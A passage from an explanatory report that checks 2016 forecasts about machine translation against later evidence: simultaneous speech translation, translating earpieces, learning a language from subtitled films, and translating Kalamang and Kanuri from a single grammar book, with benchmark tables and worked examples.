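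Systems that chain a transcription model to a translation model remain competitive. The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) runs an annual evaluation with a track for simultaneous translation, in which systems must stay within a delay limit. In 2025 a team from Charles University in Prague adapted Whisper, which normally works on finished recordings, to process speech as it arrived. Whisper translated Czech into English directly. For English into German, Chinese and Japanese, the team passed Whisper's transcript to a language model. On practice data, these chains scored 13 to 22 BLEU points above the organisers' baseline, while the Czech system gained only 2. A small team could therefore get large improvements by combining existing models, but the results do not establish that chains are better, because the languages differed and the baselines varied in strength.

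Neither result shows how a machine compares with a professional interpreter. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has come closer to measuring this. In 2024 its researchers asked human judges what proportion of a speech's information reached the listener. Their system conveyed 81.3 per cent from Chinese to English and 78.0 per cent from English to Chinese, compared with 35.4 and 41.6 per cent for the other systems they tested. In 2025 the company described a successor that speaks in a copy of the speaker's voice. Human interpreters judged it more than 70 per cent correct on difficult material, and its average delay was about three seconds, down from nearly ten in earlier products.

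A delay of three seconds is within a professional's range, but the quality is harder to judge. A written translation with a quarter of its information missing or wrong would be unacceptable, but human interpreters also drop details when a speaker talks fast or reads from a script. A useful comparison would have professionals interpret the same speeches, with judges who do not know which version is which. ByteDance also chose the speeches and the measure, and the history of Microsoft's 2018 claim about Chinese news is a good reason to wait for outside researchers to repeat the test. On present evidence, machines probably match a fluent amateur, who would find simultaneous interpretation almost impossible, but they have not matched good professionals in any independent test of this kind.

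### Ross's earpieces

Alec Ross, a former innovation adviser to the US Secretary of State, made the most specific forecast in *The Language Barrier Is About to Fall*, an essay for the *Wall Street Journal*. He wrote that in ten years people would wear a small earpiece that whispered a translation of whatever was said to them. The translation would be nearly simultaneous and in a copy of the speaker's voice, and it would work at a dinner party of eight people speaking eight languages. His readers would be able to converse in dozens of languages. Electronic Design's *Machine translators poised to climb Tower of Babel* (2016) dates the essay to 29 January 2016, which makes the deadline January 2026, although The Independent's *Language barriers may be consigned to history by earpiece gadget* gives the year as 2025.

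Ross reasoned that progress was "just a matter of more data, more computing power and better software". He wrote that Google's users already requested more than a billion translations a day and would flag mistakes, which would improve later translations. The growing number of requests is weak evidence for his forecast, because a request does not show whether the translation was right, and few users can recognise mistakes in a language they do not know. His point about data and computing power was much better. Both mattered a great deal, though mainly through neural networks, which he did not mention.

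Critics quickly rejected the date. The blog post *A perfect Babelfish in 2026?* (2016), named after the translating fish in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, objected first that people had been making the same prediction for more than half a century. That record was a good reason to distrust anyone's confidence, but a poorer guide to the date, since the earlier failures came from methods that researchers had largely abandoned.

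Translating earpieces arrived well before the deadline. Taipei Times (2019) described one already in use, the Pilot. Both people in a conversation had to wear one, and its maker found that users disliked sharing an earphone with a stranger. Other companies sold handheld translators about the size of a small smartphone, with microphones, a loudspeaker and a screen (Communications of the ACM).

The large technology companies followed in 2025. In May, Google added live speech translation to its Meet video calls, in a voice resembling the speaker's. The Wall Street Journal's *Watch Me Try Google’s Live Language Translator. It’s Wild* (2025) describes a journalist's trial of it on the day it was announced. In September, Apple added live translation to some of its AirPods, in a few languages. In December, Google began testing a version for Android users in the United States, Mexico and India that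 works with any headphones and supports more than 70 languages. A reporter's trial can show that a product works and how it feels to use, but it is too small to give an error rate, and the companies have published little data on errors.

| Ross's condition | Position in January 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A small earpiece whispers the translation | Several companies sold one | Met |
| Readers can converse in dozens of languages | Possible with Google's test version, for some users | Barely met |
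| The translation is in the speaker's own voice | Available in some video calls; Google's headphone version keeps tone and rhythm | Partly met |
| The lag is "the speed of sound" | A delay of seconds | Not met |
| Eight people can speak eight languages at dinner | No convincing public test | Not shown |
| The concept of a language barrier disappears | People still hire interpreters and learn languages | Not met |

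The condition about delay was a mistake. Sound crosses a metre in about three milliseconds, but no interpreter can translate "abgelehnt" before the speaker has said it. If "nearly simultaneous" means within a few seconds, as a professional would understand it, the products come close to meeting the condition.

Ross's ten-year forecast was therefore correct about the device and roughly correct about the date, but he was wrong to expect the device to remove the language barrier. He said "big data applied to translation" would open Indonesia, with some 700 languages, and Papua New Guinea, with 850, to foreign investors. Most of those languages have hardly any recordings or text to train on, and Google's 70 languages include almost none of them. As in 2016, a visitor to a village in Papua New Guinea needs someone who speaks the local language or has to use Tok Pisin or English.

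## Learning a new language from subtitled films

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 gave machines an even chance of learning to translate a new language from subtitled films by 2026. Whether they were right depends on the language of the subtitles, which the survey question leaves unclear. If the subtitles are in English, a leading laboratory could very probably have done this by 2023. If they are in the same language as the speech, the task is much harder, and nobody has shown that a machine can do it.

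### What the question leaves open

Grace and colleagues asked when a system could learn to translate speech from an unfamiliar language, "given only unlimited films with subtitles in the new language". The system could also use ordinary training data for other languages, such as parallel text and subtitled films.

Suppose the new language is Korean, and a laboratory has removed all Korean from its training data. The phrase "in the new language" could describe the films, the subtitles or both.

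| Films | What they supply | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Korean speech, English subtitles | Korean speech paired with its translation | Written Korean, which the task does not require |
| English speech, Korean subtitles | Written Korean paired with English | Any recording of Korean |
| Korean speech, Korean subtitles | Korean speech paired with a transcript, and pictures of the scene | Any Korean sentence paired with its translation |

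The wording slightly favours the reading that the films are in Korean with Korean subtitles. In that case the system would need the data for other languages, because otherwise only the pictures would connect Korean to anything it knows. But many people take "films with subtitles" to mean foreign films with translated subtitles, and the survey did not ask respondents which version they had in mind.

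The question also does not specify how good the translation must be. A translation that lets a viewer follow the plot might be enough, or the machine might have to match a fluent amateur. The trade news site Slator reported the forecast as a date when machines "will overtake humans", but the question does not mention human performance.

No one appears to have published a test of the task as posed. One reason is that any language with thousands of subtitled films also has plenty of text online, so a model trained on the web has already learned it. To run the test, a laboratory would have to train a large model again on data with that language filtered out. But the forecast was only about whether the task is feasible, so experiments on parts of it are still useful evidence.

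"Unlimited" can be taken to mean at least 10,000 films. If each lasts two hours and people talk for half that time, that is 10,000 hours of speech and roughly 100 million words.

### Korean films with English subtitles

Learning a new language from films is easiest when they have English subtitles. Engineers cut the soundtrack into pieces, pair each piece with the subtitle shown at that moment, and train a network to predict the English words from the sound. The pairs are imperfect because subtitlers shorten lines to fit the screen and a line may appear slightly early or late. These errors matter less with millions of pairs.

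OpenAI trained Whisper on similar material. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) put its training data at about 5 million hours of web audio with loosely matched text. Some of the non-English speech came with English translations, so Whisper learned to translate as well as transcribe. Meta trained SeamlessM4T on speech that a program had matched with translations, according to the SEAMLESS Communication Team's *Joint speech and text machine translation for up to 100 languages*.

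Keren and colleagues compared both systems with a translation version of their own model, Omnilingual ASR. The table gives average BLEU scores for translating speech into English.

| System | 21 languages (CoVoST 2 test) | 81 languages (FLEURS test) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large, version 2 | 29.1 | 17.9 |
| SeamlessM4T large | 34.1 | 24.0 |
| Omnilingual ASR, largest version | 37.1 | 23.5 |

Whisper learned to translate dozens of languages directly from sound using loosely matched captions. This does not show that a network can learn one more language from translated captions alone, because Whisper learned its 99 languages together and had same-language captions as well as English ones. It was also weak in languages for which it had little data. When transcribing 81 languages, its third version got an average of 22.6 per cent of characters wrong, against 5.6 per cent for the largest Omnilingual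 model. A group of badly supported languages accounts for much of Whisper's average.

The films would supply enough data. *Towards Unsupervised Speech-to-Text Translation* (Chung, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports a best BLEU score of only 12.7 for a network trained from scratch on 100 hours of English speech with French translations. The films would supply about a hundred times as much speech, and a network trained on them could start from what it had learned in other languages. Whisper and SeamlessM4T were available by 2023, so a leading laboratory could very probably have built a useful system by then. On this version of the question, the 2016 forecast put the milestone about three years too late.

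### English films with Korean subtitles

For many small languages, foreign films with local subtitles are far more common than local films. The subtitled films provide excellent parallel text, since existing speech recognisers can transcribe the English dialogue. At about 1,000 lines a film, 10,000 films would supply about 10 million sentence pairs. By comparison, *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) adapted translation models to 25 languages using from 11,000 pairs for Ngambay, a language of Chad, to 300,000 for Swahili.

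The task is difficult because the system must translate Korean speech without having heard any. Keren and colleagues removed 32 languages from the transcribed recordings in their training data and then tested their recognisers on those languages. One design got 26.3 per cent of characters wrong and another 31.0 per cent. With German removed, the first design transcribed "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") as "vas comt als nekstes", which is a fair record of the sounds in the wrong spelling.

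Error rates could be higher still for the films, because the recognisers' speech component was first trained on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed recordings in more than 1,600 languages, probably including many of the 32.

However, the subtitles would help correct the spelling. "Nekstes" would never occur in German subtitles and "nächstes" would occur often, so a program could choose the real word that sounds most similar. Keren and colleagues describe earlier recognisers for unseen languages that similarly combined recognised sounds with statistics about the language.

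An unfamiliar script would make this harder. The recogniser could write German roughly because it knew the Latin alphabet from other languages, but Korean has its own alphabet. Names could help. When someone in a film says "James" in English, the Korean subtitle contains 제임스, which spells out roughly the same sounds, and the recogniser could learn the sounds of most letters from thousands of such names. It could not learn from them to tell apart Korean consonants that English does not distinguish. The method would work even less well for Chinese, because most of its thousands of characters do not appear in foreign names.

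Rough translation looks feasible for languages with regular spelling, such as Spanish or Indonesian, but nobody seems to have tried it using only subtitles. It would be unsafe to count this version of the milestone as reached.

### Korean films with Korean subtitles

#### Transcribing the speech

The subtitles make transcription fairly easy. Keren and colleagues also trained a recogniser to use examples in its prompt, by giving it several recordings with transcripts from one language and then a recording to transcribe. With ten examples from a language missing from its transcribed training data, its character error rate was 14.4 per cent, about half that of the recognisers without examples.

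Ten examples are still too few. If errors were independent, an error rate of 14.4 per cent would put at least one mistake in 54 per cent of five-letter words (1 − 0.856⁵). Errors cluster, so fewer words would be affected. For the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech, the ordinary recogniser averaged 3.1 per cent, which would put mistakes in at most about 15 per cent of five-letter words. Films would supply 200 times that minimum, but they contain music, shouting and overlapping voices, and subtitles leave words out, so the error rate would probably be higher than in these tests.

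The result is a large collection of written Korean that the system cannot yet understand.

#### Aligning two languages without parallel text

Unsupervised translation means learning to translate between two languages without parallel text for that pair. Groups led by Mikel Artetxe and Guillaume Lample published the first convincing systems in 2018. Their methods rely on words having similar neighbours in different languages. For example, "dog", "catch" and "ball" often occur together in English, and so do their equivalents in French.

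A program first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. It does this separately for Korean and English. If people write about much the same things in both languages, the two sets of points have roughly the same shape, and rotating one set should lay it over the other. With a list of known word pairs, the program could find the rotation W by minimising

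Σ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖², subject to W Wᵀ = I

where xᵢ is the vector of a Korean word and yᵢ that of its English translation. The condition on W allows it to turn the points but not to stretch them.

Without such a list, the program needs another way to estimate a starting rotation. One method, MUSE, adjusts W until a second network can no longer distinguish the rotated Korean vectors from English ones. The program then treats the words that lie closest together as a provisional dictionary, recalculates W from those pairs, and repeats. If the starting rotation is bad, the dictionary is wrong and repeating these steps does not help.

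A good dictionary allows crude word-by-word translation, which back-translation can improve. The program takes a real English sentence, translates it badly into Korean, and trains the Korean-to-English translator to recover the original. The English side is always correct, so the translator learns to produce good English from poor Korean. The improved Korean-to-English translator can then help train the English-to-Korean one in the same way.

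#### When the alignment fails

The shapes match less well when the languages are very different. *Visual Grounding in Video for Unsupervised Word Translation* (Sigurdsson, Alayrac and colleagues, 2020) tested several methods on transcripts of narrated how-to videos. The table shows how often the program's first choice was a correct translation in a test of 1,500 English words.

| Method | French | Korean | Japanese |
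|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, text only | 26.3% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| VecMap, text only | 28.4% | 13.0% | 13.7% |
| MUVE, text and video | 28.9% | 17.7% | 15.1% |
| Rotation found from 5,000 known word pairs | 57.9% | 41.8% | 41.1% |

Differences in subject matter can do even more harm. In the next table, a word counts as correct if a right translation is among the program's ten best guesses.

| English text | French text | MUSE, text only | MUVE, text and video |
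|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 86.2% | 82.4% |
| Video narration | Video narration | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| Video narration | Wikipedia | 0.3% | 41.2% |
| Wikipedia | Video narration | 0.3% | 32.6% |

The text-only method failed completely when the text in one language came from an encyclopedia and the text in the other came from people explaining how to do things, even though English and French are fairly similar. Bad luck with the starting guess doesn't explain the failure, since Sigurdsson and colleagues ran MUSE 213 times and reported the best result. Under the survey question, the system can use subtitled films in other languages, which avoids this problem. It could align Korean film dialogue with English film dialogue, which covers many of the same subjects.

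#### Learning from the pictures

MUVE, the video method in these tables, is the closest published experiment to this version of the question. Sigurdsson and colleagues collected 30 to 34 million short narrated clips in each of French, Japanese and Korean, and used an existing English collection of about 100 million. If each clip has about ten words, each new language has about as much text as the dialogue of 30,000 films. They removed any video that appeared in more than one collection, so the system never had the same scene described in two languages. Transcripts from existing speech recognisers took the place of the Korean subtitles.

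One network turned each piece of narration x into a vector f(x), and another turned each clip z into a vector h(z). Training minimised

−log [ e^(f(x)·h(z)) / (e^(f(x)·h(z)) + Σ e^(f(x′)·h(z′))) ]

where the sum covers narrations and clips that do not belong together. This pulls each narration towards its own clip and away from the others. The same video network h served both languages, so "dog" and "chien" both moved towards clips of dogs and ended up near each other.

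With the video link alone, the system's first choice of translation was correct for 28.0 per cent of the 1,000 most common English words, and for 45.3 per cent of those that name something visible. A cruder method, which found similar-looking clips and treated their narrations as translations, scored 12.5 and 18.6 per cent. It did poorly partly because two people can knit on camera while talking about different things. Combining the video link with text alignment raised the results to 58.3 and 67.5 per cent.

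These are scores for single words. When the researchers tried short phrases, the system's closest French matches for "a man with a dog" were phrases meaning "walk dog" and "feed dog". Films would also give it weaker clues than how-to videos. A cook usually names the carrot while cutting it, but a character who asks "Where were you last night?" is talking about something not on the screen. Pictures would probably teach the system many nouns and actions and give it a good starting rotation, but it would have to learn the rest from the text.

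#### From words to sentences

Chung and colleagues went from words to sentences, and did so without transcripts. They used 100 hours of English speech and unrelated text from French Wikipedia. A program divided the speech into pieces that roughly matched words, turned the pieces into vectors and aligned those with French word vectors. To choose between possible French words, it added a language model's opinion to the vector similarity:

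score = log((cos + 1)/2) + 0.1 × log p

Here cos is the similarity between the two vectors, from −1 to 1, and p is the probability of the French word given the words already chosen. Suppose the speaker says that he took his money to the bank. "Rive" (riverbank) might have a similarity of 0.62 and "banque" (financial bank) 0.60. After a phrase about money, the language model might give "rive" a probability of 0.0005 and "banque" 0.02. With natural logarithms, "rive" scores −0.97 and "banque" −0.61, so the program chooses "banque".

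A final network, trained to repair French sentences with missing, extra or misplaced words, edited the output. The best BLEU score rose from 3.7 for word-by-word translation to 11.5 for the full system. The supervised network trained on the same speech paired with French translations scored 12.7, and a supervised chain of separate programs scored 14.2.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Translations with a BLEU score of 11.5 are usually hard to use, though the supervised systems also scored poorly because 100 hours is so little data. English and French are also much easier to align than English and Korean. The method depends on a technique from the same laboratory for turning pieces of raw sound into vectors that reflect meaning, so independent replication would be valuable. Korean subtitles would remove that step, making the survey's task easier in one respect.

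#### Large multilingual models

A laboratory attempting the task today would probably take a model that already translates among hundreds of languages and continue training it on the Korean subtitles, rather than align vectors for one pair of languages. The laboratory would hope that the model relates Korean sentences to patterns it learned from other languages.

Alastruey and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on how many languages models can translate. Their models, based on Meta's Llama 3, translate from about 1,600 languages and into about 1,200 with what they call non-trivial quality. By their count, the models understand more than 400 languages sufficiently well, up from about 200 for earlier systems. They also find that existing models can often understand a poorly documented language but cannot write it reliably. This is encouraging for the film task, which only requires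 translating out of the new language.

But their results do not show that a model can learn without parallel text. The training data included parallel text for many of the small languages, often from the Bible, and the widest test also used Bible passages. In the experiment with 25 languages, adding translated examples to the prompt was the more useful technique for translating out of a language, and the subtitles would provide no such examples.

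The same experiment shows how much broad training matters. An ordinary Llama model that was trained further on translations and given examples in its prompt still did not beat the multilingual model without either. Part of the multilingual model's advantage came from having already seen text in those particular languages, but Korean subtitles would also provide plenty of text.

For a language with a well-documented close relative, as Catalan has in Spanish, a leading laboratory could probably build a system in 2026 that lets viewers follow a film. Much of the vocabulary would be recognisable from the relative, and the subtitles would supply the spelling and grammar. Korean has no such relative, so a system for it would depend on the pictures, the alignment of film dialogue and general patterns the model had learned from other languages. It would probably handle common, concrete sentences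 and often fail on abstract or idiomatic ones. Without any translated sentences, it would be unlikely to match a fluent amateur in Korean, though tests of a model trained with all Korean removed could show otherwise.

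## Translating a new language from a single bilingual document

Nobody has shown that a machine can learn an unknown language from one bilingual document and then translate from that language as well as a team of experts. The closest published test used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, and gave the machine a whole grammar book. In early 2024 Google claimed that its model did about as well as a person who had learned from the same book, but only for translation into Kalamang. The milestone requires translation into English, with less material to learn from and a team of experts as the standard. The 2016 survey's forecast was a 50 per cent chance of reaching the milestone by 2033, about seven years from now.

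### What the question requires

Grace and colleagues asked when a machine could match a team of human experts at translating a text from a newly discovered language into English. The machine would have one other document that exists in both languages, like a Rosetta stone. They told respondents to assume that this document contains every word of the text and that the language is difficult.

The question does not say how long the document is, which matters more than any other detail. The comparison with a stone suggests a page or two. A document that short would lack some of the words in most other texts, so the text to translate would have to be very short or on a closely related subject. But a Bible with English on facing pages is also a single document, and its roughly 31,000 verses are nearly three times the number of sentence pairs that Alastruey and colleagues used to adapt a translation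 model to Ngambay. With that much parallel text, the task would be ordinary low-resource translation.

"Every word" is also ambiguous. It could mean every dictionary word or every exact form, and the difference is large in a language whose verbs have hundreds of forms.

The standard is relative to the experts' performance. If the document leaves something unclear, the experts cannot know it either, so the machine only has to use the same evidence as well as they do.

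### A worked example

Suppose the bilingual document consists of four sentences in an invented language.

| Sentence | Translation |
|---|---|
| Nara pilon tama. | The woman sees the dog. |
| Pilo naran tama. | The dog sees the woman. |
| Pilo gerun ruke. | The dog ate the bird. |
| So gerumin ruka. | She eats the birds. |

The text to translate is "So pilomin tame."

*Tama* comes last in both of the top two sentences, so it probably means "sees". From these sentences alone, *nara* could mean "woman", with *-n* marking the one who is seen, or "dog", with *-n* marking the one who sees. The third sentence mentions a dog and contains *pilo*, but has neither a woman nor *nara*. So *pilo* means "dog", *nara* means "woman", and *-n* marks the object of the verb.

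*Gerun* therefore means "bird" as an object, and *ruke* means "ate". In the fourth sentence *gerumin* has an extra *-mi-*, which must mark the plural. *Ruka* ("eats") and *ruke* ("ate") differ only in the last vowel, and *tama*, another present-tense verb, also ends in *-a*. The remaining word, *so*, must mean "she".

The new sentence then splits into *so*, *pilo-mi-n* and *tam-e*, and means "She saw the dogs." Neither *pilomin* nor *tame* appears in the document. The solver has to assume that the endings work the same way on other words, which would fail for a verb as irregular as English "go", whose past tense is "went".

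It remains unclear whether *so* means only "she" or also "he" and "it". Many languages have a single pronoun for all three, and Kalamang's *ma* covers both "he" and "she". Reasoning can't settle the question because *so* appears only once in the document. A team of experts would also have to guess "she", although a careful team would note that it was a guess.

### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

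Garrett Tanzer and colleagues published the Kalamang test in 2023 under the title *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. About 130 people speak Kalamang, on the Karas Islands off West Papua, Indonesia. Sebastian Ruder, a language-technology researcher, writes in his newsletter article *True Zero-shot MT* that the language suits such a test because it is almost absent from the text that models train on, has no close relative with many speakers, and uses the Latin alphabet. The community also gave permission for the researchers to use the language.

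The main material was a 500-plus-page grammar by the linguist Eline Visser, which mixes explanations with over a thousand translated examples. Most examples have a gloss underneath that labels each part of each word. For instance, *bal se sorat koraru* means "The dog has bitten the fish", and the gloss shows that *sor* is "fish" and *-at* marks the object, as *-n* does in the invented language. Tanzer and colleagues added a word list and several hundred more translated sentences.

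The models of 2023 could not process the whole book at once. For each test sentence, a program selected similar dictionary entries, translated sentences and grammar passages, and put them in the prompt for the model to learn from, which is called in-context learning.

The human competitor was Tanzer himself. According to *True Zero-shot MT*, he read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks, consulting the translated examples and the internet. The scores are in chrF, which measures how closely a translation's character sequences match those of a reference translation.

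| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Human learner | 51.6 | 57.0 |

Anthropic's Claude 2 was the best model overall, but all the models trailed the human learner. Claude 2 trailed by about 7 points when translating into English and 11 into Kalamang.

The human score is a weak standard because it comes from one beginner who had read one book. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* that he may also have had an advantage over the models, because he could learn from the test sentences as he worked through them, whereas a model starts afresh on each one. They also think the test, with 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, may be too small to support general conclusions.

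### Gemini 1.5 and the claim of equality

In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could accept a prompt of a million tokens (the words and word pieces that a model processes), more than enough for the whole grammar. Google claimed in *Our next-generation model* that, given the grammar, the model could translate from English into Kalamang about as well as "a person learning from the same content". *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's chrF score as 59.1, compared with 57.0 for the human learner.

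Shaw and colleagues repeated Google's test of Gemini 1.5 on Kalamang and got a chrF score of 59.0. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released more than a year after Gemini 1.5, scored 58.2. These scores are effectively tied, because Shaw and colleagues estimate the random error on a Kalamang score at around 3 points. Aycock and colleagues also cite an estimate that two systems must differ by about 3 points before more than nine in ten people agree on which is better.

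The lack of progress between the two models could mean that GPT-4.1 was no better at learning a language, or that chrF scores in the high fifties are close to the highest achievable here. A correct Kalamang sentence loses points if its wording differs from the reference, and a beginner cannot know which of several correct wordings a native speaker would prefer.

Google did not claim equality in its announcement for translation into English, the direction the milestone covers. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, reported a human rating of 4.36 out of 6, according to Computer Weekly. The rating is hard to interpret because, as Aycock and colleagues note, the rater was the human learner, who was not fluent in Kalamang and was also rating his own translations. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation in Gemini 1.5 Pro Launch* placed the claim among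 the recurring announcements of human parity in machine translation. The comparison is fair in one respect, since Microsoft's 2018 claim about Chinese news also depended heavily on who the judges were.

### Examples and explanations

Google's result seemed to show that a model can read a grammar and apply its rules. To test this, Aycock and colleagues split Visser's book into its translated examples and word pairs, about 18,000 words, and its explanations, about 81,000 words. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family as the one in Google's test. They scored the output with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and pairs of words, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

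| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English | Share of words in the English reference translations that appear in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0% |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 66% |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 | 69% |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 77% |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 | 88% |
| Example sentences, word list and 400 more sentences | 40.7 | 46.6 | 84% |

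For translation into English, the examples alone scored as well as the whole book. Adding the explanations to the fullest set of examples lowered the score by half a point and made the prompt almost four times as long. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples, but the lead shrank to 0.7 when the researchers put the example sentences in a regular layout with their glosses.

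The published reference translation of the test sentence *Ma kaleuna ning* is "He has a kidney-disease." Gemini translated it as "You are very kind." without any material, "He is sick." with the examples, and "He/She is not sick." with the whole book. Plain chrF, an automatic score, gives 9 to "He is sick." and 11 to "He/She is not sick." The wrong translation scores higher because it is longer and happens to share more letters with the reference.

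Aycock and colleagues explain most of the differences by vocabulary. Over 17 different prompts, the share of the words in the reference translations that appeared somewhere in the prompt accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in scores into Kalamang and 87 per cent into English. Fitting a straight line to their published figures for translation into English gives

S = 13.5 + 0.31 × c

where S is the chrF++ score and c is the percentage of words in the English reference translations that also appear in the prompt. The survey question guarantees only that the document contains the words of the new language. But even if it contained every English word as well, so that c was 100, the line would give a score of about 45. That is no higher than the best prompts had already reached, and well below what Gemini scored on the same sentences in German, French or Spanish. If the line is roughly right,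 having every word in the document, in both languages, would not have been enough for this model. It would also have needed to work out how the words fit together. The estimate is crude, though. The three prompts with the most translated sentences all lie above the line, so a richer document might do better than it predicts.

Vocabulary does not fully account for the results either. The explanations contain nearly as many of the English words as the examples do (66 and 69 per cent), yet translation into English scored 7 points higher with the examples. A word is probably harder to learn when a linguist mentions it in passing than when it appears in a translated sentence.

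This result is encouraging for the milestone, because a bilingual document consists entirely of translated sentences, and a machine may do nearly as well without the grammar. In a further test, Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation model, NLLB, on the book's roughly 1,200 example sentence pairs. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, level with Gemini prompted with the whole book, and 28.6 into English, about 6 points behind Gemini. Ordinary training was therefore a reasonable substitute for a giant prompt when translating into Kalamang.

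In the same study, Gemini got better at telling correct Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, and at labelling the parts of words, when it had a summary of the language's grammatical features along with the examples. The summary listed points such as whether Kalamang has a definite article. So the model could use grammatical facts in a convenient form, but its translation did not consistently improve. The experiments used a small 2024 model that answered immediately, without first working through the sentence as many later models do.

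### Leaked test sentences

A model that saw the test sentences and their translations in training could repeat them without learning anything from the book. Aycock and colleagues found that the test sentences had been online since November 2020, in a dictionary database and its public code repository. Google had argued in its technical report, which Slator quotes, that the model had to rely on its prompt because a language with fewer than 200 speakers has "virtually no presence on the web".

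They argue that this does not undermine their results, because Gemini did so badly without any material. It translated a mention of a kidney disease as a compliment, which a model that had memorised the answers would not have done. This is good evidence against word-for-word recall, but a model might still retain a little Kalamang from training, which the prompt helps to bring out.

Newer models are more likely to have seen Kalamang in training, because Visser's grammar is free to download under an open licence and many papers now include Kalamang sentences with translations. A high score from a 2026 model would therefore be weaker evidence than the same score in 2024. Anyone who runs the test again should also report the score without the book. GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 chrF into Kalamang without the book, so most of its performance still came from the prompt.

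Outside knowledge gets in through borrowed words as well as leaks. One test sentence, about medicine for new mothers, contains *untuk* and *kalo*, which are Indonesian for "for" and "if". Any large model has learned Indonesian. This sometimes causes errors. In one translation, the name Camat became "the District Officer", which is what *camat* means in Indonesian. A newly discovered language might have no borrowings from a language the model has learned.

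### Tests on other languages

In *Back to School*, Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024) tried the same method on 16 languages with GPT-4 Turbo, which could fit a grammar of up to a couple of hundred pages in its prompt. They compared four prompts: none of the material, a word list, the word list with translated sentences, and both of these with the grammar. For translation into these languages, the word list with sentences worked best for 12 of the 16. For translation into English, the prompt with the grammar worked best for six languages, and the prompt with no material worked best for six others, probably because the model had already learned those languages from the web.

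Kalamang was one of the six languages that gained from the grammar. Adding the book raised its score into English from 27.6 to 34.8 chrF++. The score for Natugu, a language of the Solomon Islands, rose from 9.9 to 23.7. These gains don't necessarily contradict Aycock and colleagues, because Hus and Anastasopoulos used whole grammar books, including their example sentences, and the extra examples may account for the gains. Hus and Anastasopoulos suggest that grammars help most when a language has fewer than a thousand translated sentences, which is compatible with both studies.

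Shaw and colleagues ran a more demanding test on Kanuri, which has nearly ten million speakers around Lake Chad but little digital text. The 1981 grammar they used existed only on paper until they scanned it, so GPT-4.1 was very unlikely to have trained on it. They extracted 2,001 translated sentences from the book and supplied a dictionary. A linguist who knew no Kanuri did the same task by hand, glossing each English sentence, looking up the words, and then consulting the relevant sections of the grammar.

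The researchers had native speakers translate the same 102 English sentences. Other native speakers then translated every version back into English, and an English speaker who did not know which was which chose the one closer to the original meaning. If the beginners had been as good as native speakers, the judge would have chosen their version about 51 times. The published percentages correspond to the following counts.

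| Translator into Kanuri | chrF | Times preferred to a native speaker for meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with whole grammar | 17.7 | 10 of 102 |
| GPT-4.1 with example sentences only | 19.2 | 14 of 102 |
| Linguist with whole grammar | 19.3 | 13 of 102 |

The model and the linguist performed equally, and both were far worse than a native speaker. They did even worse on how natural the Kanuri sounded. Shaw and colleagues had also expected the grammar to help with sentences about humanitarian aid, which the book's examples hardly cover, but it made no difference to the judgements of meaning for those sentences.

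This is the best available comparison with a trained linguist, and it suggests that a 2025 model could equal one expert with the same books. It has two weaknesses as evidence for the milestone. The linguist worked alone, and he was writing a language he did not know, which is much harder than reading it. A reader can often work out from the text that *gerumin* means "birds", but to write the word, a translator must know every ending and choose the right one. Experts translating into English would do much better than 13 out of 102, and it is not clear that the model would match them.

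The Kanuri scores also show how easy the Kalamang test was. GPT-4.1 scored about 57 chrF on Kalamang with translated sentences in the prompt, but only 33 on simple Kanuri sentences from a language course and 19 on harder ones. The Kalamang test sentences are short and were collected as part of the same work as the examples, so they share much of their vocabulary and subject matter with them.

Researchers have also tried to train models in the general skill of using reference material. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, took small open models with 3 and 4 billion weights and gave them sentences from 11 little-documented languages and dialects, each with dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and passages of grammar. The model wrote several translations of each sentence. A program scored them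 with chrF, and training made the better ones more likely. The advantage of translation i was

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its score, and μ and σ are the average and the standard deviation of the scores in its group. An above-average translation therefore counted in its favour even if it was poor in absolute terms.

They then tested the 4-billion-weight model on translation from English into five languages that were not used in this training. Before the training, the model averaged 18 chrF points. Conventional training on correct translations lowered the average to 9, although it had worked best on the languages used in training. Training by reward raised the average from 18 to 27, and the Kalamang score from 26 to 35. A score of 27 is still too low for useful translation, but the improvement carried over to languages from other families. A leading laboratory could apply the same method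 to a far larger model, and the survey's definition of feasible depends on what such a laboratory could do.

Other studies summarised by Šnajdr and colleagues mostly agree that examples and vocabulary help. Work on Manchu, the language of China's last imperial dynasty, found that dictionaries helped more than grammar. A study of constructed languages found that models can learn something from descriptions of grammar alone, especially after training on worked reasoning, but struggle with complicated rules. Constructed languages deserve more use, because a researcher who invents one in private can be certain that no model has seen it.

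### Linguistics olympiad puzzles

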